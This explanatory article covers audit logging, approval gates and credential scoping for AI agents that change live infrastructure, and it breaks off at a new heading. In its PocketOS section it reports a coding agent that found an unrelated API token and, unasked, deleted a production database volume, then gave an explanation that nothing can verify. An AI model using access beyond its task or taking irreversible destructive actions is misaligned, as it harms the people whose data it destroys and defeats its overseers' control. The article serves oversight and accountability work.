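# Audit logs and enforced limits for AI agents that run infrastructure

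## How an operations agent changes a live system

An operations agent is an AI system that can call tools to inspect and change live infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases, networks and configurations that an organisation's software depends on. Engineers give it work that an on-call colleague would otherwise do. It reads logs and metrics to look for the cause of a fault, then proposes or carries out a repair, such as restarting a service or deleting a resource. Some agents wait for a person to approve each change, while others act first and report afterwards. The organisation needs an audit log so that people can later reconstruct what the agent did. It also needs limits, enforced by a program outside the model, that block certain changes. The route a request takes from the model to the machine determines where each of these controls can be placed.

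An operations agent chooses its actions during the run, whereas a script's actions are fixed in advance and a reviewer can read them before anything runs. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a guide to the company's own agent, describes the same symptom leading to a restart on one occasion and to extra capacity on another.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* and describe autonomy as a ladder. An agent on rung *k* has authority $A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}}, T_k^{\text{write}}, G_k)$, where $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools that only read, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ is the set of tools that can write, and $G_k$ is the set of gates (policy checks, approvals, rollback rules) that the agent cannot bypass. Within write authority, they separate proposing from executing, so an agent may draft a configuration change without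 being able to apply it. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. Vendors now sell both kinds.

### Current products and their permission modes

AWS DevOps Agent, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), investigates incidents in a customer's cloud accounts. AWS's earlier security documentation described tools that could open tickets and support cases but could not otherwise alter resources. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, the company introduced directed actions, which are operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are on by default. Actions that create or modify resources are off until the customer enables them, and each one then needs an operator's approval. Even with approval, the agent cannot delete resources, alter the permission boundaries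 that constrain it, or pass a role to another service, according to the AWS guide cited in Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (2026). AWS wants operators to delete resources themselves, with their own credentials.

Microsoft's counterpart is Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping services available). According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, the agent has two modes. In Review mode, it proposes an action and waits for approval, which only a user with the administrator role can give. In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports what it did. The approval step covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post to a Teams channel without approval unless the customer adds further rules.

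Review is the default for the agent as a whole, but only as a fallback, and incident response plans and scheduled tasks both default to Autonomous. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *Run modes* gave Review as the default for incident response plans, and Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents. An administrator who relies on the older default may find that the agent has acted before anyone reviewed the action.

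Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, builds an agent into its dashboard. Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes the agent in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of its safeguards, as an assistant that manages services and diagnoses failed deployments with a specific set of tools. The agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review before deployment.

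### The path of one request

Takayama tested the whole process on AWS, using a demonstration application with a broken network connection. The agent investigated and wrote a mitigation plan that included CreateRoute, an operation that adds a route for network traffic.

Takayama started the task by telling the agent in chat to carry out the plan; in other cases an alarm or a schedule may start the work. The model's output was only text, and part of it was a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The agent software around the model picked up this request. Nothing in the network had changed yet, and this is the earliest point at which software can stop a specific action. For example, Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes checkpoints that customers can attach to Azure SRE Agent. They run before a tool call and can allow it, deny it or ask a person to decide.

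AWS's agent paused here for approval, and Takayama pressed Approve. AWS's *ApprovalAction* specifies the fields in the reply that resumes a paused run. The reply can include the identifiers of the waiting tool call and the approval request, a value of APPROVED or REJECTED, and the text of the button the person pressed, such as "Approve Exact" or "Approve Broader".

The agent then needed a credential, a piece of data such as a token or key that proves to another system who authorized a request. That system checks the request under an identity called the principal. Here the principal was a role that Takayama had registered for the agent, and it permitted nearly every AWS operation outside identity and account management. The temporary credential for each approved action also carries a session policy, which permits only the approved operation and resources. A request succeeds only if the role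 and the session policy both permit it. AWS builds session policies from its own list of supported operations. In Takayama's earlier attempt to restore a deleted firewall rule, the role allowed the operation, but the agent could not proceed, apparently because the operation was not on that list.

An agent can also switch identities in the middle of a task. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that the agent normally acts under its own identity, but when that identity lacks a permission, an administrator can let the agent use theirs for a single operation.

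The request, with its credential, reached the control plane, the interfaces through which people and programs create, change or delete infrastructure. Examples include a cloud provider's API and the API server of Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines. A policy engine is a program that evaluates rules on a request and returns a decision. AWS's permission system does this when it compares a request with the role and the session policy. The enforcement point is the component that holds the request, queries the policy engine and carries out its decision. AWS allowed Takayama's request and added the route. Takayama saw the route in the console, and the application recovered.

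Many teams put another stage in front of the control plane. They describe the infrastructure they want in versioned files (infrastructure-as-code), and a tool such as Terraform compares the files with what is running, lists the changes it would make, and then applies them. An agent on such a team edits a file instead of calling the API. Reviewers and policy engines can examine the listed changes before the tool applies them.

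| Step | What can record the action | What can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The chat, ticket or alarm system | Rules on who may give the agent work |
| Model output and tool call | The agent software | A check that runs before the tool |
| Approval | The service that asks for it | The person who answers |
| Credential | The service that issues it | The same service, by withholding or narrowing it |
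| Planned change in files | The version history | A reviewer, or a policy engine that reads the list of changes |
| Control plane | The provider's activity log | The enforcement point |
| Changed resource | The resource's own state and history | Nothing; only recovery remains |

The records near the top of the table differ in kind from those near the bottom. The agent software can store prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results, which together form the agent trace. AWS keeps such a journal for DevOps Agent and states that the agent cannot modify recorded entries. A trace covers only what passes through the agent software. The provider's log, which on AWS is a service named CloudTrail, records requests where the provider receives them, whether they come from agents, scripts or people. It can therefore capture an agent's requests even when the agent leaves the route its designers intended.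 In CloudTrail, AWS attributes each approved action to the operator who approved it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about a day later, when recent data was still missing. Abdelwahab wrote Railway's account after the recovery. They agree on the central event but differ on tokens and backups.

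The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Once it had a working token for the hosting provider's API, it was effectively an operations agent. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that engineers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, the disk storage that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

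Railway's API did not require confirmation. Abdelwahab confirms the token, the call and the target, and explains that the API handled the request as it would one from a deployment script. The token was valid, so the deletion ran. Railway's own agent has a built-in approval step, but it did not apply because Cursor called the control plane directly.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. He writes that Railway's token page gave no warning that the same token could delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limit by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also had tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that Crane's token had account scope, the widest available. He concedes that the page did not make the choice obvious. His reply answers part of the complaint, since a project token would have confined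 the agent to one project, or to one environment within it. But the only option he describes with finer permissions is OAuth, which Railway designed for third-party applications acting on behalf of a user. He mentions no ordinary token that allows domain changes and forbids deletions.

Crane writes that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He restored it and spent the Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while people arrived to collect cars that the system no longer showed as reserved. He reports that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab says that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard,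 and that Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer. Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of its data back, but he does not specify which copy Railway used. Crane's statements of loss describe the situation on that Saturday, before the recovery.

Railway then changed its API. The dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the API erased them immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announces that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. He promises that Railway will take another look at the token page. Even with the delay, Railway would accept the same request from an agent with the same token, but the owner would have two days to notice and undo the deletion.

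Written instructions to the model did not prevent the call. Crane says two sets of them failed: Cursor's system prompt and the rules his team had written for the project. The rule that the agent later quoted forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so read literally, the rule did not cover storage volumes. Better wording might have changed this run, but it would not have changed the valid token and request that Railway received, because a prompt does not limit anything outside the model.

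The other lesson is that an agent's explanation of its action is generated text, not a record of what caused the action. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted. It listed the principles it had violated and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect staging only. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent "on the record, in writing". Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security firm Keeper Security, told ITPro, in *Nine seconds was all it took*, that the explanation was "revealing". But the model composed it from the conversation so far, as it composes any other output, and had no log of its own computation to consult. It could have written the same account of a guess whatever had led to the call.

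Parts of the confession can be checked. An agent trace would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request, which the agent denied in its confession. No entry in a trace or an API log could confirm the guess, or Abdelwahab's remark that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", because Railway's API received a request and a token, and neither contains a reason.

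## What an audit log must record

Anyone investigating the PocketOS deletion would want to know what the agent did, whether a rule forbade it and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for a violation. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from that evidence and reaching a verdict. A team has to build auditability in before anything goes wrong, because later analysis cannot recover a field that no component stored and that left no other trace.

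An audit log needs an entry for every relevant action, including those that succeeded and those that a check refused. Most teams already collect data about their agents for debugging, but a sample of runs that shows a developer why an agent is slow may omit the one deletion in dispute in an audit. AWS's design guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists logging only errors as a common mistake and recommends separate log streams for debugging and compliance. Nian and colleagues add that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can still be inadequate for an audit if it omits approvals and the caller's identity.

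### The five conditions

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to give, and write it as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it occurred, $\nu$ is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, $r$ is the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ is the protection of the supporting record against alteration. Each element depends on one condition:

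- action recoverability, for $s$
- lifecycle coverage, for $c$
- policy checkability, for $\nu$
- responsibility attribution, for $r$, which means following the delegation chain back to whoever started the task
- evidence integrity, for $\sigma$, which usually rests on hash chains and signatures

The first three determine which events and fields a log must contain, and an invented run shows how their metrics work. An agent must delete an old production database. It requests the deletion, and a gateway refuses because nobody has approved it. An operator then approves it. The agent sends the request again, the cloud provider returns a rate-limit error, and the agent's third request succeeds. The run has four relevant steps: the refused request, the approval, the failed request and the successful one. The log records only the last two. Each entry gives the operation, database, environment, time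 and result, but not the arguments.

Let $S_{\text{rel}}$ be the set of policy-relevant steps, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, and let $\hat F(s)$ be the set of fields about step $s$ that an auditor can recover from the log. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant steps that appear in the log at all:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{\text{rel}} : \hat F(s) \neq \varnothing\}|}{|S_{\text{rel}}|} = \frac{2}{4}$$

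Record fidelity measures how much survives about the steps that do appear. If $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the set of those steps and $F_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is the smallest set of fields from which an auditor could reconstruct the effect of $s$, then

$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\text{obs}}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{\text{obs}}(s)|} = \frac{5}{6}$$

since both entries hold five of the six necessary fields. The two metrics measure different failures. A log with a line reading "tool called" for every action has full coverage and almost no fidelity. Record fidelity also counts all fields equally, so the respectable 5/6 hides the fact that the missing arguments include whether the agent asked for a final backup.

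To measure lifecycle coverage, Nian and colleagues divide a run into segments of consecutive steps in the same phase. The three segments in this run are the refused request, the approval, and the two-step execution. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of segments that an auditor can identify from the log, here 1/3. Gap burden is the total length of the missing segments, here two steps. An auditor with this log would see a deletion that failed once and then succeeded, but not that a gateway had earlier refused it. The same two entries could come from an agent that waited for approval or from one that bypassed the refusal.

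An auditor cannot calculate these metrics from the log alone, because coverage is the fraction of events that the log records, and the log does not show which events are missing. If there is no approval entry for the deletion, perhaps nobody approved it, or perhaps the approval was not recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open. A team can measure coverage in a test, where it knows what the agent did, or compare the log with a second log that the agent software does not write.

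Policy checkability concerns structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking a rule against a log $\mathcal{L}$ returns comply, violate, or $\bot$, which means undecidable from this log. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of rules that do not return $\bot$. Suppose the organisation has two rules, one against production deletions outside a maintenance window and one against production deletions without prior approval. The log in the example records the operation, the environment and the time, which is enough to decide the first rule but not the second, so the rate is 1/2. Another metric, audit detection latency, is the time between a violation and the earliest moment someone could establish it from the log.

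Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when all the main metrics, including those for attribution and integrity, reach thresholds that the organisation sets. They offer no guidance on where to set these thresholds, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. For now, the framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a score.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

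Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* explains why the second rule fails. Let $\pi$ be a structural policy that requires a set of fields $F_\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the set of steps whose entries could help decide $\pi$, including any approval steps. If $S_\pi$ is not empty and some required field $f$ is missing from $\hat F(s)$ for every $s$ in $S_\pi$, then $\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$.

The proof takes a few lines. To decide the rule, an auditor needs every required field to appear somewhere among the relevant entries:

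$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat F(s)$$

The field $f$ belongs to the left side but to none of the sets on the right, so the condition fails. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but its consequence is easy to overlook because the number of entries does not appear in the argument.

To apply the rule "no production deletion without prior approval", an auditor needs the operation, the environment, the time of the deletion, and an approval identifier that leads to a decision with its own time and scope. Suppose the log records a production deletion at 14:05:44 but no approval identifier, and the team's chat contains a message from 14:05:31 that reads "fine, go ahead with the cleanup". The message may refer to this deletion or to one of several other jobs the agent was running. However many entries the log has in this format, the auditor cannot establish a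 violation, and the operator who remembers approving the deletion cannot prove it.

The software that writes the log should include the `approval_id` field in every entry, even when there is no approval to record. If the gateway writes `approval_id: null` whenever it has looked for an approval and found none, an auditor can tell that a completed production deletion with that value is a violation. If the field were missing, the auditor could not tell whether an approval existed.

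The proposition gives a condition under which a rule is undecidable, but a rule is not necessarily decidable once every required field appears somewhere in the log. If the log holds two production deletions and only one has an approval identifier, the inclusion above is satisfied, but nobody can judge the other deletion. Each relevant action needs its own value, and that value must lead to an earlier approval that covers the same operation and resource. "Required" must also mean required for the case at hand, or the proposition would rule out some logs that are good enough. For example, if the only deletion in the log took place in staging, an auditor can tell without any approval field that the agent complied with the rule.

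A team should write its rules before it fixes its log format, because otherwise the log may lack fields the rules need. AWS's guidance, for example, suggests a starting set of fields with a timestamp, a trace ID, an agent ID, a session ID, the operation type, the decision rationale and the outcome. These make a log easy to search, but a log with only these fields could not show whether an agent followed the production-deletion rule, because none of them holds the resource, the environment or the approval.

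### The agent trace

No single component that handles a request receives all the information such a rule needs. The agent software produces the agent trace, and the main attempt to standardise the trace's contents comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how programs report on their own operation. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define one span for each model call and another for each tool execution.

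The tool span should carry the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call. Arguments and results are "opt-in", so the software omits them until someone turns them on. The conventions also exclude system instructions, prompts and model outputs by default, because they are large and often sensitive. With default settings, an auditor would learn that a tool called `delete_database` ran at a certain time without an error, but not which database it deleted.

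Of the three sources, only the trace can contain the conversation, the documents the agent retrieved and the order of its steps. However, it covers only instrumented software. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls that automatic instrumentation does not cover. TinyFish's opinion piece *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* objects that OpenTelemetry's conventions identify an agent by name, identifier and version, which is enough for a developer who wants to find a faulty build, but do not identify who authorised the agent to act or under what constraints.

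OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are also unfinished. They carry the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* sends readers to a separate repository for the current text. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the vendor TrueFoundry's blog, that the move happened in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Existing instrumentation is supposed to keep its older field names unless a user opts into the new ones, so two agents in the same company may describe the same event differently, and an auditor will need to know which version each trace follows.

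### The gateway log

A gateway receives each tool call before it runs, so it can record the arguments exactly as the agent sent them, whether it allowed the call, and which version of the rule it applied. It can also record refused calls, which never reach the cloud provider and so don't appear in the provider's log.

Nian and colleagues describe one such gateway, Aegis, which members of their group built. Aegis allows a call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide. For each call it stores the tool name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and it records a hold and an approval as separate events. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. These figures come from the developers and still need independent confirmation,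 but if they are roughly right, the added delay is a weak reason to go without a gateway log.

Aegis records the component that made the call and the session it belonged to, but not the whole delegation chain above it. Any gateway also records tool calls, which may not match changes one for one. A tool named `clean_up` may send forty requests to the provider, and the gateway may hold a single entry for them. When an agent calls the provider directly, as Cursor did when it called Railway's API, the gateway has no entry.

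### The control-plane log

The provider's log can capture even requests that bypass the gateway, but how much it records depends on settings many teams never check.

In Kubernetes, the API server can write an audit event for each request. An administrator supplies an audit policy, a file that assigns one of four levels to each kind of request:

- `None` stores nothing.
- `Metadata` stores the user, the time, the resource and the operation, without the content of the request or response.
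- `Request` adds the content of the request.
- `RequestResponse` adds the content of the response as well.

The server can write an event at several stages of the same request. `RequestReceived` is written when the request arrives, before the server processes it. `ResponseStarted` marks the start of the reply and applies only to long-running requests, such as a client watching for changes. `ResponseComplete` marks the end of the reply, and `Panic` marks an internal failure. Entries from different stages of one request share an audit identifier. For most purposes the auditor needs `ResponseComplete`, because `RequestReceived` does not contain a result.

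The Kubernetes API server logs no audit events until an administrator supplies a policy and a destination for the log. Managed Kubernetes services choose their own settings. Even the most detailed logging level has a gap for deletions, because a delete request contains options for the deletion, not a copy of the object. If nothing saved the object's earlier state, the audit log may show who deleted it and when, but leave no way to tell what it contained.

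CloudTrail, the AWS log, divides most activity into management events and data events. Management events are operations that create, configure or delete resources, such as deleting a database instance. Data events are operations on the contents of a resource, such as deleting one file from a storage bucket or one item from a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database service. AWS accounts keep 90 days of management events without any setup. To keep them longer, a customer creates a trail, which by default includes management events but not data events.

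The default log records an agent's deletion of a DynamoDB table, but not its deletion of every item in the table, although the business loses the same data. An SQL command that drops a table, sent over an ordinary database connection, is neither kind of event, and only the database's own log can record it. A team should list the ways its agent can destroy data and check that some log covers each one. It should repeat the check after upgrades, since vendors change defaults, as Microsoft did with the approval setting for incident response plans.

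A control-plane log does not contain the prompt, the gateway's decision or, in most systems, the approval. It is useful to an auditor mainly because it is independent of the agent software. If it shows a deletion under the agent's identity that has no matching entry in the gateway log, either the agent reached the provider by another route or the gateway failed to write its record. Either is worth investigating, and an auditor can find the mismatch only by comparing the two logs.

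### A complete record of one database deletion

The following record, also invented, fully describes the run from earlier in this section. It joins entries from the three sources under one identifier, `action_id`.

```json
{
  "action_id": "act-7f3c",
  "run": {
    "started_by": "staff:4471",
    "ticket": "OPS-4182",
    "agent": "ops-agent",
    "agent_version": "3.4.0",
    "trace_id": "tr-91b2"
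  },
  "request": {
    "operation": "DeleteDBInstance",
    "resource": "orders-old",
    "environment": "production",
    "arguments": {
      "skip_final_snapshot": false,
      "final_snapshot": "orders-old-final",
      "delete_automated_backups": false
    }
  },
  "approval": {
    "approval_id": "apr-208",
    "requested_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:11Z",
    "decided_at": "2026-10-05T14:05:31Z",
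    "decided_by": "staff:2096",
    "decision": "approved",
    "covers": ["DeleteDBInstance", "orders-old"]
  },
  "state_before": {
    "read_at": "2026-10-05T14:05:39Z",
    "status": "available",
    "size_gb": 220,
    "newest_backup": "2026-10-05T03:00:00Z"
  },
  "attempts": [
    {
      "attempt": 1,
      "tool_call_id": "call-11",
      "gateway": {
        "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:10Z",
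        "decision": "deny",
        "reason": "APPROVAL_MISSING",
        "rule": "prod-delete",
        "rule_version": 14,
        "approval_id": null
      },
      "control_plane": { "sent": false }
    },
    {
      "attempt": 2,
      "tool_call_id": "call-12",
      "gateway": {
        "time": "2026-10-05T14:05:40Z",
        "decision": "allow",
        "rule": "prod-delete",
        "rule_version": 14,
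        "approval_id": "apr-208"
      },
      "control_plane": {
        "sent": true,
        "principal": "role/ops-agent-delete",
        "session": "act-7f3c",
        "request_id": "req-a1",
        "result": "error: rate limit"
      }
    },
    {
      "attempt": 3,
      "retry_of": 2,
      "tool_call_id": "call-13",
      "gateway": {
        "time": "2026-10-05T14:05:44Z",
        "decision": "allow",
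        "rule": "prod-delete",
        "rule_version": 14,
        "approval_id": "apr-208"
      },
      "control_plane": {
        "sent": true,
        "principal": "role/ops-agent-delete",
        "session": "act-7f3c",
        "request_id": "req-a2",
        "result": "accepted"
      }
    }
  ],
  "state_after": {
    "read_at": "2026-10-05T14:16:02Z",
    "status": "absent",
    "final_snapshot": "available"
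  }
}
```

The gateway creates `action_id` when it receives the first request and returns it to the agent software, which adds it to the trace. Later attempts at the same operation on the same resource have the same `action_id`. The gateway also uses it as the name of the temporary session under which the request runs, so that it appears in the provider's log. On AWS, CloudTrail stores that session name as part of the caller's identity. The provider's reply contains a separate request identifier, which links each attempt to a single entry in the provider's log.

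An auditor can use this record to check whether the agent followed the production-deletion rule. Attempt 3 deleted a production database at 14:05:44 under approval `apr-208`, which an operator gave 13 seconds earlier for that operation and that database, so the agent complied. Attempt 1 shows that the gateway enforced the rule when there was no approval. The rule version matters because someone may edit the rule later, and an auditor should judge the deletion by the text that applied at the time.

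The provider's result is "accepted" because a provider typically replies when it starts a deletion, before the resource is gone. The record therefore needs a second check of the resource some minutes later, including the final snapshot, a backup made just before the deletion. After the PocketOS deletion, a field like this would have given Crane much of what he needed to work out whether anyone could recover his database.

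The component that assembles this record may make mistakes, so the team should keep the original entries from each source. Where the joined record disagrees with the originals, an auditor should rely on the originals.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Several people have proposed a common format for such records. The most detailed proposal covered here is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It requires twelve fields in every entry: the entry's own identifier, the time, the agent, the agent's version, the session, the type of action, the action's details, the outcome, a level of trust in the agent's identity, two links to the previous entry, and when the entry was written relative to the action.

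| Example record | Agent Audit Trail draft |
|---|---|
| Run, agent and version | Mandatory |
| Operation | Mandatory action type, plus the tool name for a tool call |
| Arguments | Hash only |
| Resource and environment | No defined field |
| Approval | Optional link to the entry that authorised the action; optional details of a human override |
| Rule and version | Optional policy reference, on decision entries |
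| Denied attempt | Outcome "denied", with optional reason codes |
| Retry | No defined field |
| Identity that made the request | No defined field for the principal; optional name of the mechanism, such as a bearer token |
| State before and after | Defined for the agent itself, not for the resource it changes |

The format allows extra fields in the action details, so a team could add the resource, the environment and the retry number. But an outside auditor could not count on those fields being present or having the same names. From the defined fields alone, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the production-deletion rule, because a hash of the arguments does not show which environment the agent was working in.

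The draft goes further than the example by giving each entry a `record_phase`, which shows whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif argues that an entry written afterwards can document what happened but cannot prove that a check took place first. The draft therefore requires software to write an entry for a denied decision before execution. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it requires an entry before any action that changes external state, and another should follow the action.

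The draft defines the outcome "success" as an action that completed as intended, but in an entry written before execution, the word means only that the agent had permission to proceed. A search for successful deletions would therefore return some that failed, unless the auditor also filters by phase. A format with separate words for "authorised" and "completed" would avoid this problem. The software that writes an entry also sets its phase, and may set it falsely. A false value violates the format under the draft, but an auditor can't distinguish a late entry labelled as an early one from a correctly labelled entry without comparing it with times from another system.

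The draft is one person's proposal and has no official standing, even if a supplier advertises compliance with it. Its author, Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, published the current revision on 19 August 2026, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless he renews it. He gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the earlier version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual submission with no IETF stream. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite one as anything other than work in progress.

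### Whether reasoning text belongs in the log

Many models write out their reasoning before they call a tool. AWS includes a decision rationale among its standard fields, OpenTelemetry omits model output unless a user opts in, and Sharif allows only a hash of the reasoning.

The argument for keeping the text is that it helps an investigator find the fault. It may show which document the agent relied on or which false assumption came before the action, and the investigator can check parts of it. If the text mentions a recent backup but the trace contains no call that looked for one, the agent had no evidence from that run that the backup existed. In the PocketOS case, text from before the deletion might have shown whether the agent thought the volume was a staging volume. That text would have been better evidence than the confession, because the model wrote it before the deletion and it could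 have influenced the decision to delete.

But like the confession, it would not have proved the cause, because a model can act on something that its stated reason leaves out. Some model providers also return a summary instead of the full reasoning. The text also tends to contain material that should stay out of a log. AWS wants a rationale in every entry, but it also warns against including credentials and personal information in reasoning traces.

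Investigators often use incomplete evidence, which is a fair reason to keep an agent's written reasoning as a lead, but not to make any rule depend on it. If the reasoning contains the sentence "the user has approved this", an auditor still needs the approval service's record to find out whether the user did. Nian and colleagues similarly define the unit of an audit as the policy-relevant action and exclude the model's internal states.

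Unlike the model's text, a policy engine's reason can be checked by rerunning the rule. If the gateway writes `APPROVAL_MISSING` under version 14 of a rule, an auditor can run version 14 on the same inputs and confirm the result. It makes sense to put the engine's reason in the audit record and the model's text in a restricted store under the same identifier. A hash by itself, as in Sharif's draft, can confirm that a surviving text is the original, but it is useless if nobody kept the text.

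### Keeping secrets and personal data out

Proposition 1 gives a team reason to record more fields, but doing so increases security and privacy risks. A log with full arguments may hold passwords, access tokens and customers' names, which makes it a target for theft. Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also require organisations to limit the personal data they keep.

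Nian and colleagues argue that privacy constrains the design of a log but does not justify having no log. They propose selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but admit that they have not established which of these methods leave a record good enough for an audit.

AWS recommends that software remove personal data before it writes a log entry, reasoning that everyone who later reads an unredacted log is a data-protection concern. This protects people well, but it cannot be undone. If the software removes a value needed to check a rule, no one can tell from the log whether the action complied with that rule.

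Sharif goes further and bans raw inputs and outputs from the record, with hashes in their place. An auditor can use a hash to check a value they already have, but could not tell from the hash alone whether the agent had asked for a final backup. A hash also doesn't always conceal the value. When there are only a few thousand possibilities, such as the customer numbers of a small firm, someone can hash each one and look for a match. Organisations are therefore safer following the draft's advice to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form" than relying on its statement that nobody can reverse its content hash to recover the data.

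For many rules about infrastructure, the conflict is smaller than it looks, because Proposition 1 also shows what a team can leave out. To decide whether a production deletion had approval, an auditor needs the database's name and environment, but not its contents or password. Even a rule about sensitive data may need only a label. Nian and colleagues give the example of a ban on external network calls after access to a certain class of data without sanitisation. An auditor can apply this ban without seeing the data if each entry names its class. The example record likewise uses staff numbers instead of names, since the auditor can ask for a name when the case requires it.

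Passwords are hard to remove from free-form arguments such as shell commands, SQL statements and whole configuration files, because they can appear anywhere in the text. A filter that searches for patterns may miss a password, or may remove the name of the table along with it. In Kubernetes, logging a change to a Secret (the object that holds passwords and keys) at the `Request` level copies the secret value into the audit log, so administrators usually log Secrets at `Metadata`. For commands and queries, the gateway can extract the operation and the target into ordinary fields and send the full text to an encrypted store with its own access controls. OpenTelemetry recommends a separate store for sensitive content in production, and Sharif requires one for any raw data that a team keeps.

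When software removes a value from the log, it should keep the field and replace the value with a marker such as `"redacted"`. An auditor can then tell a deliberately withheld value from one the agent never supplied.

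## Who is responsible for a logged action

Asking who deleted a database can mean asking which identity sent the request, which component chose the deletion, or which person or organisation is accountable for it. The answer is usually the same for all three if an engineer typed the command, but the answers tend to differ if an agent was involved. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who requests a task, the actor that chooses an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different.

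Suppose the invented deletion of `orders-old` involved two agents. Staff member 4471 asks `ops-agent` to clear out unused databases. `ops-agent` passes the job to `db-agent`, a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a task). `db-agent` takes on a cloud role named `db-delete` and sends the deletion request. The provider's log shows the role, but it is harder to tell which agent chose the database. `ops-agent` may have named it or left the choice to `db-agent`, and an auditor would need both agents' traces to find out. The people who might be held responsible for the deletion include the employee who asked, the operator who approved, the team that runs the agents and the company's management. A log can only supply facts, while company rules, contracts and the law determine which of them are responsible.

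Text that an agent reads can also influence the agent's choice. If a ticket contained the sentence "orders-old is safe to delete", its writer contributed to the deletion without delegating anything. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it could flow. Identities and tokens help an auditor with the authority graph, but the auditor still needs the trace for the content graph.

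Nian and colleagues measure responsibility attribution as the share of actions whose full chain an auditor can recover. By this measure, an entry that shows only `db-delete` fails, even though it identifies the immediate caller.

### When an agent uses an engineer's credential

The quickest way to connect an agent to infrastructure is to run it on an engineer's computer with the engineer's credential. The provider then logs everything the agent does under the engineer's name. The entry correctly records whose credential was used, but it doesn't show whether the engineer or the agent acted. Other fields, such as the name of the client software, may suggest that an agent was involved, but the client supplies that name itself.

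The confusion can hurt or protect the engineer. An agent that runs on a schedule at night can leave entries in the name of someone who was asleep. An engineer who deletes the wrong database by hand can say that the agent did it, and no one can disprove it from the provider's log. The company also cannot count its agents' changes separately, so it cannot tell whether they fail more often than manual ones. In the PocketOS case, the token was Crane's, and a log that identified callers only by token would have attributed the agent's actions to him.

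### A separate identity, and a credential for each task

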